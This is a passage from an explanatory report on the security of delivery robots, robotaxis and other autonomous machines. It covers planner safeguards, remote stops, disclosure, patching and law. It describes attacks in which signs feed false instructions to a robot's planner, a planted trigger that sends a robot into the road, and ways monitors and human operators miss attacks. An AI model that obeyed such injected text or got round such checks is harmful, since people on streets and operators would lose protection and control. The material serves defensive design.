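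A list of permitted actions alone would allow the new plan, because travelling and opening the lid are both normal parts of a delivery. A list with limits would reject it for two reasons, since the yard isn't in the order and nobody there has the customer's code. A check against rules about injury would also allow it, because the yard is safe. PROTEA's judge might recognise the theft, but losing something important was the kind of harm that judges missed most often. If a separate program had read the sign, the planner would never have received the instruction. An operator could catch the change if the question they were asked showed both addresses.

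Other false instructions would get past different checks:

| False instruction | List with limits | Safety rules | Separate sign reader | Asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sign makes the robot wait on a tram line | Misses it, because waiting is permitted | Catches it if the map shows the line | Catches it | Misses it if the robot asks only about lids and addresses |
| A sign makes the robot wait at the gate for an hour | Catches it only with a time limit | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it for the same reason |
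| A thief uses the customer's account to add a new address | Misses it if customers may change the address | Misses it | Misses it, because the text isn't on a sign | Catches it if the real customer gets the question another way |
| A planted trigger sends the robot into the road | Catches it only if the list limits the route | Catches it if the map shows the road | Misses it, because the fault is in the planner | Misses it unless the robot asks about route changes |

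The company should start with the enforced limits, because they work even when the planner is completely wrong and they don't add to the operators' work. It should add the separate sign reader next. Plan checks are most useful for catching dangerous combinations of permitted actions. The company can reserve questions for the few changes that the other checks can't judge, such as a new address.

A safety monitor that acts while the robot is moving could still stop it from hitting someone, but would not prevent a careful delivery to the wrong door. To guard against a planted trigger, the company also needs to know who trained the planner and on what data, because every check in the table works only if someone anticipated the harmful plan.

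## Giving people a takeover and a stop that work under attack

When a robot does something its checks weren't designed to catch, a person may have to stop it or take over. The person needs a working connection and enough time to use it, and an attacker can try to take away either.

### Approving, supervising or only stopping

Designers can give people different amounts of power over a device. An approver has to agree before the device acts, and a supervisor can step in while it acts. Someone with only a stop control can halt it but not redirect it.

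| Role | Main advantage | Main drawback | What an attacker could do in that role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The device does nothing important until someone agrees | The device has to wait, and people may approve out of habit | Approve a bad action |
| Supervises and can steer | The person can solve problems that the software can't | One person has to follow many devices | Drive the device |
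| Can only stop it | The control is simple to build and test | The person can't move the device out of danger | Halt the device |

Approval takes up the most time. Suppose each of the 2,000 delivery robots crosses six roads an hour, and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each crossing. Approvals would then be full-time work for 33 of the 40 operators. Each would see 360 crossings an hour, nearly all of them safe, so they would very likely start approving out of habit.

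Robotaxi companies mostly use something between approval and supervision. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies in the US, says that remote staff generally advise the car and leave the driving to it. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo told the senator that it has never used remote driving on US roads. Some of its staff can make a stopped car move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they had done this only in training. Ruling out remote driving limits what an attacker could do with a stolen staff login, but also leaves Waymo's staff fewer ways to free a stuck car.

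All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to doubt that a car would reject bad advice from an attacker, especially if following the advice would break a traffic rule without making the car hit anything.

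The delivery company can combine the roles by having people approve rare changes, such as a new address, and supervise ordinary driving. Many more people could have a stop control than a steering control, because a false stop usually does less harm than a false steering command.

### Operators on the street and in the control room

A person standing next to a robot can see the whole street and press a button even when the network is down, but can't do this for 50 robots at once. A remote operator can look after that many, but sees everything slightly late.

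Markey's office asked the companies how long a message takes to travel between a car and its remote staff. The averages ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Motional's data took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to return. In 380 milliseconds, a car at 60 km/h travels 6.3 metres and a delivery robot at 1.5 metres a second travels 57 centimetres, not counting the time the operator takes to think. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Remote advice is usually less urgent than remote driving, and no study or US standard sets a limit on its delay.

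An attacker could therefore make steering unsafe by delaying the video without cutting it off. The robot can guard against this by timestamping each video frame and rejecting steering commands that respond to an old one. It should still accept a stop command, because a late stop is usually better than none. If the link fails completely, the robot has to reach a safe state by itself, as several of the robotaxi companies say their cars do.

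### Wired and wireless stops

A wired stop button on the robot can cut power to the motors through its own circuit, so an attacker who controls the navigation software can't disable it. However, somebody has to reach the button. A wireless stop works from a distance but depends on a radio link that an attacker can jam or imitate.

*ZeloS* (2025) describes a test vehicle with a switch on its body and a certified wireless stop, either of which removes the driving force from the wheels. These stops work separately from the vehicle's ordinary safety software. The wheel units also stop by themselves if commands from the main computer cease, so an attacker can't keep the vehicle moving just by silencing that computer.

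*Athena* (2026), which presents a tracked rescue robot, reports a test of a wireless stop in five settings, including 12 metres away in the open and the same distance through the wall of a building. The researchers switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each setting, and it worked reliably. The longest delay was about twice a person's reaction time. These results are good evidence that a wireless stop can work over short distances and through walls, but nobody tried to interfere with the signal, so the test doesn't show whether the stop would work under jamming.

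Athena cuts its own power if no message arrives for 300 milliseconds, so an attacker who blocks the radio also stops the robot. But ordinary radio faults can stop it too. Suppose a delivery robot is sent ten messages a second and stops when three in a row are missing. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the robot will stop needlessly about once every 28 hours. At 5 per cent, it will do so about every 14 minutes. Across 2,000 robots, even the lower rate means about 71 false stops an hour, and losses on a mobile network tend to come in bursts, which would make false stops more frequent. A short time limit therefore suits a nearby handset better than a control room across the city. The delivery robot should wait longer before it reacts to a lost mobile link, and rely on its own safety monitor in the meantime.

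Cutting the power is also the wrong response for some machines. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that a four-legged robot that loses power on a staircase may fall. A humanoid can fall even on a flat floor. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a monitor that continuously estimates whether the robot would stay upright if someone pressed the stop button at that moment. The robot could then avoid movements that it couldn't safely interrupt.

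*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a stop for factory humanoids. When someone presses the button or steps through a light curtain, the robot must come to a balanced standstill and stay still until an operator acknowledges the stop. Requiring acknowledgment also helps against attackers, because if releasing the button restarted the robot, one forged message could undo the stop.

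The same design treats the emergency stop as a supplementary measure, in line with the international standard for such stops. The light curtain and the workspace layout provide most of the protection for people. A pavement has neither, so the delivery robot must rely on its low speed and its safety monitor, and a stop button can't make up for a monitor that doesn't work.

A button would still have helped the man whose mobility scooter a Serve robot kept bumping into. The delivery company could fit one that any passer-by can press, as long as it only pauses the robot and calls the control room. If people pressed each robot's button for fun three times in a 12-hour day, and an operator spent a minute on each press, answering them would keep eight of the 40 operators busy.

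### A robot dog that could lock out its operator

The takeover channel can itself be the weak point. The Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics, is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of its control app. The last column of this table gives defences that would address each one:

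| What the system wrongly trusted | What an attacker could do | Suitable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi | Watch the cameras, steer, and use the emergency stop | A login for each operator, with its own permissions |
| A modified copy of the control app | Join an operator's live session unnoticed and send some commands | One controller at a time, and a display of everyone connected |
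| Messages with no proof of who sent them | Cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control | Authenticated messages, and a stop that uses another channel |

INCIBE rates all three as high severity, with scores of 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7. The attacker has to be on the robot's local network, which rules out distant strangers but not someone within Wi-Fi range who has gained access to it. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026), the US record of the lockout flaw, repeats INCIBE's score without an assessment of its own.

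Being locked out is at least obvious to the operator. A hidden second user may be worse, because the operator will probably blame the robot's odd movements on a fault and carry on.

Ghost Robotics does not appear to have announced a fix. INCIBE knew of none in July, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found that the advisory still listed none on 4 December. The company may have sent updates to its customers privately, as military suppliers sometimes do. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), a catalogue entry for the lockout flaw, contains no evidence that anyone has used it in an attack. The entry recommends keeping the robot on a separate network and sending the operator's commands through an encrypted tunnel. These measures would keep impostors out but wouldn't help against jamming.

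Nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had warned that an attacker could record the traffic between the same robot and its control tablet, imitate the tablet and take full control. The cause was also a lack of authentication, and that advisory listed no fix either.

If a robot's steering and stopping use the same link and the same login, an attacker who takes over one gets both. The delivery company should therefore make each robot accept a stop through a second route, such as another mobile network and a separate server with its own keys. Only one operator at a time should have permission to steer, and that permission should expire after a minute or so unless the operator renews it. If someone else takes over, both the control room and the previous operator should see the change immediately.

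### Can people recognise an attack?

A secure takeover channel is of little use if the operator doesn't know when to use it. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, studied whether people can tell when false satellite signals have sent a drone off course. The operator compares the drone's camera view with its reported position on a map. If the map shows a coastline and the camera shows a road junction, the reported position is probably false.

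In the simulation, 36 people each supervised three drones in one 18-minute session and six in another, while counting road junctions in the camera images and steering the drones around hazards. Each person received 15 warnings of a possible hijacking, 7 of which were false alarms. The real warnings appeared 10 to 20 seconds after an attack began.

The participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alarms. Twelve people lost at least one drone. Participants who took longer to decide were right less often, perhaps because the difficult cases took longer. Supervising six drones instead of three led to much more damage from hazards but had no clear effect on recognising attacks. People who played more video games did better. Zhu and colleagues identified two main strategies for checking a drone and found no significant difference in accuracy between them.

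These are respectable results for people with little training, but the task was easier than real supervision. A warning told participants which drone to check, so they never had to notice an attack themselves. The camera images were also always genuine, whereas an attacker who had broken into the drone might falsify those too.

Real attacks were also far more common than they would be in a delivery fleet. Suppose only 1 warning in 100 is real and the operators perform just as well. Out of 1,000 warnings, they would recognise about 8 of the 10 real attacks, but they would also treat about 158 of the 990 false alarms as attacks. Only about 1 in 20 of the robots they took out of service would have been under attack. After a few weeks, they might well stop taking the warnings seriously.

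The company could instead have operators check robots at chosen times. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a mathematical game between the operator's side and an attacker to plan when a drone should ask a person to confirm its position. If each delivery robot asked for a ten-second check once an hour, the checks would occupy between five and six operators.

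Drivers, by contrast, have to judge whether taking over would make things better. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) put people in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway while they did a word search on paper. In one drive, a ransomware message with the driver's name and a demand for £200 appeared on the car's screen as the car began to overtake. In another, the turn signals failed without warning. The car never prompted anyone to take over, but the participants knew that they could, and that they were responsible if the system failed.

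Of the 37 people who finished, 9 took over after the ransomware message and 6 after the turn signals failed, which is not a significant difference. Nobody took over in a drive without a fault. After the ransomware message, steering varied about three times as much in the cars people took over as in the cars that kept driving themselves. Some of that difference is normal because people steer less smoothly than software. But one driver crashed 4.02 seconds after the message appeared, enough time for a car at 60 miles an hour to travel about 108 metres.

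The ransomware had not affected the driving, so the people who did nothing were safer than those who reacted. None of them had any way of knowing this. In a real attack, the same message could appear while the brakes were failing. A car should therefore show the driver what still works, using a display that the entertainment system can't change.

The experiment can't give a typical takeover time, because the car never prompted participants to take over. The sample was also small, and the software failed to record driving data for four or five people in each condition. Still, participants had some advantages over a remote operator, since they were sitting in the car and had only one vehicle to deal with. An operator with 50 robots has to find the right one, open its video and work out where it is. If this takes ten seconds, the robot will travel 15 metres, nearly twice the width of an ordinary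 crossing.

### When every robot asks for help

On an ordinary day, the control-room operators in the example have time to spare. If each robot needs one minute of help every two hours, the 2,000 robots need 1,000 minutes of help an hour. The forty operators can provide 2,400, so they are busy about 42 per cent of the time.

If all the robots send requests at once, each operator has 50 minutes of work waiting. The average robot waits more than 24 minutes before anyone looks at it, and the last waits 49. The control room can also fail when requests are spread out, because the queue keeps growing while they arrive at more than 2.4 times the usual rate, or more than one per robot every 50 minutes.

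Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests came in so fast that a backlog built up, leaving cars waiting in the road for answers.

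The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among the just over 800 cars that entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

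Waymo (2026) later said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each, slightly fewer than the 50 robots per operator in the example. The figure dates from February, so staffing on the night may have been different. Outsiders can't properly repeat the calculation for a real fleet, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help.

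Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo also blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the slow answers on the hotline. The overload therefore took away the cars' helpers and the city's way of reporting the problem at once. The delivery company should have separate staff for calls from the police and fire service, even if they have little to do on most days.

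No attacker was involved in San Francisco, but someone could get the same result by making many robots request help at once, without breaking into any of them. Jamming satellite navigation across a district might be enough. The attacker could then use the confusion to hide another attack, such as a takeover of one particular robot.

Answering requests in order of arrival makes the backlog more dangerous than necessary. If 100 of the 2,000 waiting robots are in the road, 40 operators can clear them in three minutes by dealing with them first. Each robot should therefore include in its request whether it is blocking a road. The order also matters when one vehicle is blocking another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre, points out that robotaxis were blocking one another during the power cut, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as a separate problem.

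### Exercising authority in advance

These results support the objection that people are too slow and inattentive to be a safeguard. Operators in the drone experiment missed about a fifth of the attacks even though a warning showed them where to look. In San Francisco, the remote staff may have given good answers, but many came too late. A fleet of this size is not under human control if that control requires a person to react within seconds.

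People can also control a robot by setting limits before anything goes wrong, which it then obeys even when nobody is watching. The delivery company can decide in advance that its robots may not exceed walking pace, enter certain streets or cross a road at a dark traffic light. All 2,000 robots can then apply those limits immediately. Waymo moved in this direction after the power cut. Its head of product management told the city that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark junctions don't need to request help.

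This solves the backlog, but an attacker who could forge such an instruction would remove a human check from every vehicle in the fleet at once. The delivery company can reduce the danger by putting stricter limits on permissive instructions than on cautious ones. A single supervisor could order the whole fleet to slow down or wait at the kerb. An instruction that lets robots do more than usual should need approval from two people, apply to one district, and expire after an hour.

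Permission to operate can expire too. Suppose each robot needs a fresh permit every five minutes, signed by a computer that is separate from the fleet server. If attackers take over the server and block the stop command, a supervisor can stop issuing permits. Each robot would then travel at most 450 metres before going to a safe state. With 15-minute permits, the limit would be 1,350 metres. The shorter period gives more protection, but a five-minute network failure could then stop the whole fleet, so the company has to choose a period that suits its network.

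Limits set in advance depend on somebody foreseeing the problem. Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights, which it says worked well in smaller power cuts, but the rule failed when nearly a third of the city lost power. The company had more warning of a storm in November 2026, and The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo reduced its fleet beforehand. At least two cars still got into difficulty on flooded streets before the company paused the service.

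The objection is therefore right about emergencies that unfold in seconds, where the delivery company should rely on limits and the safety monitor. It is much weaker for decisions that take minutes, such as whether to close a district or bring the fleet home, because a person may know about a storm or fire that no robot has information about. The company can test whether its staff are ready by holding drills. On a quiet morning, it could have 200 robots send help requests at once, block the main stop channel without telling the operators, and time how long the operators take to notice and use the other channel.

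## Finding and fixing flaws after sale

Drills show how well staff cope with an attack, but they don't remove the flaw that made it possible. People discover many flaws only after a device goes on sale, so the manufacturer needs a way to learn about them, fix them and install each fix on every device in the fleet.

### Hired testers and uninvited ones

A manufacturer can hire a red team, as DARPA did for its helicopter. The contract sets out which parts the testers may attack, for how long, and how much they learn about the design beforehand. After the repairs, the same testers should try again, because a repair may block only the route they used. A test covers only one version of the software, and the next update can add new mistakes.

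Hiring two teams gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws in the delivery robot and the second, working separately, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 10 are about half of all the flaws:

total flaws ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different flaws, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

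Outside researchers found the Shark and Unitree flaws. To benefit from such research, a manufacturer needs a public contact for reports and a promise not to sue anyone who follows its rules. VicOne, a firm that specialises in vehicle and robot security, asks in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for a detailed technical description and a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw works). This keeps out vague reports but could also put off a customer who has only noticed that the app opens a neighbour's delivery. IOActive (2026), a security firm that looked at how robot makers answered reports in 2017 and 2026, describes one company that refuses reports altogether.

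### When to publish

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the manufacturer first and publishes after a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an early catalogue of robot flaws, set the deadline at 90 days. Without a deadline, a manufacturer could keep an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely, and owners can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. But publishing before a fix is ready also informs attackers. Researchers can limit the damage by explaining how to defend the device and withholding working attack code.

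Unitree responded very differently to two reports of flaws. Two researchers, Makris and Finisterre, reported the flaw with the shared Bluetooth key in May 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the company stopped replying in July, so the researchers went public. Unitree acknowledged the problem in a statement on 29 September. In 2026, it fixed its cloud service before Laflamme published. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Laflamme praised the security team's quick response and earned $6,700 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws.

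Even then, owners had to wait for clear information. When The Hacker News covered the flaws in August, it could not verify which software versions contained the fixes. An announcement of a fix should therefore identify the first safe version and explain how to check which version a robot is running.

### Knowing what is inside the robot

Manufacturers also inherit flaws from their suppliers. A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. If a flaw turns up in a library that decodes camera images, the manufacturer can search these lists and see within minutes which robots use the library.

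Scanning tools automate this by matching component names and versions against published CVE records. But *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) points out that no reliable mechanism tracks which patches a system has installed. If engineers repair an old library without changing its version number, for example, a scanner may keep reporting the flaw. The delivery company should query each robot for the software it is running and compare the results with the inventory.

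There can easily be more matches than engineers have time to deal with. Simon and colleagues note that severity scores are only a limited guide to which flaws attackers will exploit. Many companies therefore also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Even if that probability stayed at only 2 per cent for twelve such periods, the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw at least once would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. The estimate also doesn't account for what a hijacked robot could collide with.

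Published attack code is another sign of danger, but it has become harder to interpret. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87 per cent of its total for all of 2025. Fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws. The usual reason VulnCheck rejects an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no attack code.

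### The robot vulnerability database

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It lists published flaws in robots and drones, and in the AI software that they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives these results from the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
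| Attackers could exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Attackers could exploit it over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 robot-specific | 65.5% |
| The flaw could have serious physical safety effects, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 robot-specific | 31.8% |
| There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 robot-specific | 49.8% |

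Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required an attacker to touch the hardware. This supports prioritizing wireless links and cloud accounts, but the percentages don't describe robots in general. More than three-quarters of the assessed records are not specific to robots. The database also contains only flaws that somebody found and published, and a cheap vacuum with Wi-Fi is much easier to study than a hospital robot. Physical attacks are probably under-represented, since all ten car attacks that Breier and Hou collected needed physical access.

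Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) argued in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* that general vulnerability databases contained too little detail about robot flaws and gave a biased picture of them. A specialised database can add the missing detail, though it may not correct the bias.

The figure for fixes may also be too low. The other 128 flaws have no confirmed fix, but manufacturers may have repaired some of them without announcing it. The rate for AI software was 90 per cent, but part of the difference may come from better records, because much of that software is open source and anyone can see the repairs. An owner who can't find out whether a fix exists still has to assume that there isn't one.

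VicOne helped build the database and sells security services to robot makers and operators, so it has a commercial interest in robots appearing insecure. In *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*, VicOne calls the Robotic Hacking Community vendor-neutral, but the firm supports the group and ran a robot-hacking contest at its August event. The records come from public disclosures, so others can check them. The count of 81 flaws with possible safety effects warrants more caution because it depends on the group's judgement.

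### How long the fleet stays exposed

A fix protects only the robots that have installed it. Suppose that half of the delivery robots still without it update every 30 days. After *t* days:

exposed robots = 2,000 × 0.5^(*t* ÷ 30)

| Days after release | Robots still exposed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 500 |
| 90 | 250 |
| 180 | 31 |

After 90 days, 250 robots are still exposed, which is plenty for an attacker. The average robot is exposed for 43 days, a total of about 86,600 robot-days across the fleet.

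The formula assumes that every robot without the fix is equally likely to update. If 100 of them sit in storage and never update, 338 are exposed after 90 days, and the number never falls below 100. Recalls that depend on owners to act can also be slower. The Jeep recall had reached 38 per cent of vehicles after about three months, while the formula would give 87.5 per cent.

The time it takes to write the fix can matter even more. SharkNinja repaired its cloud service 141 days after the first report. If the robots' manufacturer took that long, the fleet would accumulate 282,000 robot-days before the update was available, more than three times as many as during the slow rollout.

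A flaw becomes more dangerous once its fix is released, because attackers can compare the old and new software to see what changed and then attack robots that haven't updated. Before publication, perhaps only the researcher knows about the flaw. The company therefore gains most by installing updates quickly in the first days after release.

It could do this by making updates compulsory. If it tried the fix on 20 robots for a day and then updated 660 robots a night at the depot, the whole fleet would have the fix after three nights. Total exposure would be 3,960 robot-days, less than a twentieth of the slow rollout's total.

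### Forced updates and the owner's choice

An owner who delays an update also puts other people at risk, and a pedestrian can't choose which software a passing robot runs. This is a good argument for compulsory updates on machines that move among the public. The argument is weaker for a robot lawnmower in a fenced garden, although attackers can use even that to reach other devices on the home network.

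Owners also have reasons to refuse updates. An update can remove a function they paid for, or introduce a fault on the busiest night of the year. Compulsory updates also give the manufacturer more of the power that worried Ruter in Oslo. And they spread mistakes faster, so one that would have reached half the delivery fleet in a month could reach all of it in three nights.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets out a compromise that becomes binding in December 2027. Where automatic security updates suit the product, the manufacturer must switch them on by default but let the owner postpone them or opt out. Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must also supply security fixes separately from new functions, so that owners can get a fix without accepting changes they don't want.

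For the delivery robots, a deadline would be better than an opt-out. The company could choose when to install each fix within 14 days, after which a robot without it would not leave the depot. If the updates were spread evenly over the 14 days, total exposure would be 14,000 robot-days, about a sixth of that of the slow rollout. The company would also still decide whether to run the robot at all. But an attacker who forged a deadline could ground the fleet, so the robots would have to authenticate deadlines as carefully as the updates themselves.

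### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI models have made flaws much easier to find. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published results in which its Claude models, given a program's code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known past flaws of a kind that older tools tend to miss. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the models also found more than a hundred new flaws in one part of the Linux kernel, which many robots use. Maintainers were still fixing them in early December.

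Attackers can also benefit. IOActive describes research in which an AI agent tested consumer robots with only the product name and access to each robot, and no documentation or earlier research. IOActive concludes that a lack of specialised knowledge no longer holds attackers back.

Even a large company can struggle to keep up with repairs. According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April. A manager told colleagues in May that the model was finding flaws faster than Microsoft could fix them. A robot maker with a dozen programmers would find it much harder to keep up.

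Finding flaws is useful even when there isn't time to fix them all, because engineers can choose which to repair first. Suppose an AI tool finds 200 flaws in the delivery robot's software, 25 of which an outsider could reach over a network. If the manufacturer can fix only 40 before attackers start using similar tools, picking them at random would fix about 5 of the reachable flaws. Starting with the reachable ones would fix all 25 and leave time for 15 others.

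AI-assisted searching helps defenders even when repairs lag, if somebody sorts the results well. Defenders also have the source code, which outsiders usually lack. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and may combine several that looked harmless separately. Attackers also have reason to steal the defenders' list of unrepaired flaws. AI can also speed up writing repairs, but developers must still test a change to the braking software on a real robot, which takes time.

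### The end of support

The manufacturer eventually stops issuing fixes. If it supports the delivery robots for five years and they last for eight, new flaws go unfixed for the last three years. At six serious flaws a year, the robots will have 18 unfixed serious flaws by the time the company scraps them. The company can't protect the robots by disconnecting them, because they need the mobile network to work.

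The company should therefore find out the end date before it buys, and either negotiate a longer period or plan to replace the robots sooner. The inventory of components should also record when each supplier's support ends, because a promise to support a robot for eight years is worth less if the maker of its main chip stops issuing fixes after four.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The rules vary widely by device:

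| Law | Devices | Main requirements | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | A certified process for managing security throughout the vehicle's life | In the EU, new types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 156 | The same, plus some trailers and farm vehicles | A certified process for software updates | The same for cars, vans, lorries and buses |
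| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products sold in the EU | Reporting now; secure design, updates and support later | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UK connected-product rules | Consumer products that can connect to a network | No shared default passwords, a contact for reports, and a published support period | Since 29 April 2024 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds | No covered software or hardware from suppliers linked to China or Russia | Software from model year 2027, hardware from model year 2030 |

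Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to watch for attacks on its vehicles after sale and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires a vehicle to return to its previous software, or go to a safe state, if an update fails. Neither regulation applies to a pavement robot that doesn't need approval as a road vehicle.

The Cyber Resilience Act very probably covers the delivery robots if the manufacturer sells them in the EU. It also covers the manufacturer's remote services where the product needs them to work, which matters because many recent flaws have been in such services. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report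 within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

ComplexDiscovery explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A researcher's demonstration isn't enough, so Shark would probably not have had to report the flaws in its vacuums even if the reporting duty had applied at the time. The duty also covers products sold before December 2027. Organisations that maintain open-source software must report too, but only to the extent that they are involved in developing the products, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

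The Act exempts vehicles that need EU type approval for road use, along with medical devices, certified aviation products, certain marine equipment and products made exclusively for defence. It still covers consumer drones that need no aviation certificate. Small companies have to report too, but authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that reporting began on schedule. The law has been in operation for less than three months, which is too short to tell whether it leads to faster repairs.

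The UK rules cover a household robot vacuum but not a delivery robot sold only to businesses, and the government exempted cars in 2025. The rules require a manufacturer to publish how long it will provide security updates, but set no minimum. The European Act will generally require at least five years of updates, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

The US rule, which took effect in March 2025, mainly restricts who can supply the software that connects a car to outside networks or drives it, so careless code from an approved supplier would pass. The rule allows some older Chinese or Russian software to stay in use, but only if suppliers linked to those countries have not maintained or altered it since 17 March 2026. A carmaker that keeps such software therefore can't ask the original supplier to repair it. The rule's weight limit excludes city buses like those in Oslo.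 Pavement robots are very probably excluded too, because the rule covers vehicles made mainly for public roads.

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 155. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and must recall those with a safety defect, but federal guidance on cybersecurity is voluntary. A delivery company buying pavement robots in Britain or the United States would therefore have to write most of its protection into the purchase contract, including a deadline for repairs and an end date for support.

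## Telling the public about the risks, and what that does to adoption

A delivery company can write security requirements into a purchase contract, but someone buying a robot vacuum can't, and a pedestrian has no contract. The buyer and the pedestrian depend on what companies and governments tell them about the risks, and this information may have little effect. People may not hear about a risk, may hear about it and buy the device anyway, or may choose a device carefully and then never install an update.

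### What people know and worry about

Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior*, interviewed 24 people about connected devices they had bought. Most had not considered privacy or security before buying. They became concerned later because of media reports, friends' opinions or something odd the device did. Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that warnings often come too late to affect the purchase.

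Worry about self-driving cars goes back further. In 2015, Kyriakidis and colleagues published an online survey of about 5,000 people in 109 countries. Nazari, Noruzoliaee and Mohammadian (2023), in *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles*, cite it when discussing fears of malfunctions and cyber-attacks, and conclude that the public has remained concerned about safety since.

Surveys often combine hacking with other worries, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *Shaping the Future of Urban Mobility* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 856 responses from Shanghai residents to a survey on autonomous vehicles (AVs) in early 2023. One item was "I am concerned that the computer systems of AVs are hacked", but the analysis combined it with other risks, such as legal liability. People who perceived more risk were less willing to use the cars, though willingness depended most on how useful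 they thought the cars were.

People also rank security differently once they know what it means. For *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (March 2026), Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues asked 163 people in the UK how desirable ten features of a self-driving car were. Safety and reliability came top, and "cyber" came last, below comfort and design. Some participants said they hadn't understood the word. When the researchers gave new groups in the UK and Japan a definition of about 31 words for each feature, cyber rose to fifth place in both countries, just behind cost. Safety remained well ahead, but the comparison is slightly artificial because hacking can make a car unsafe.

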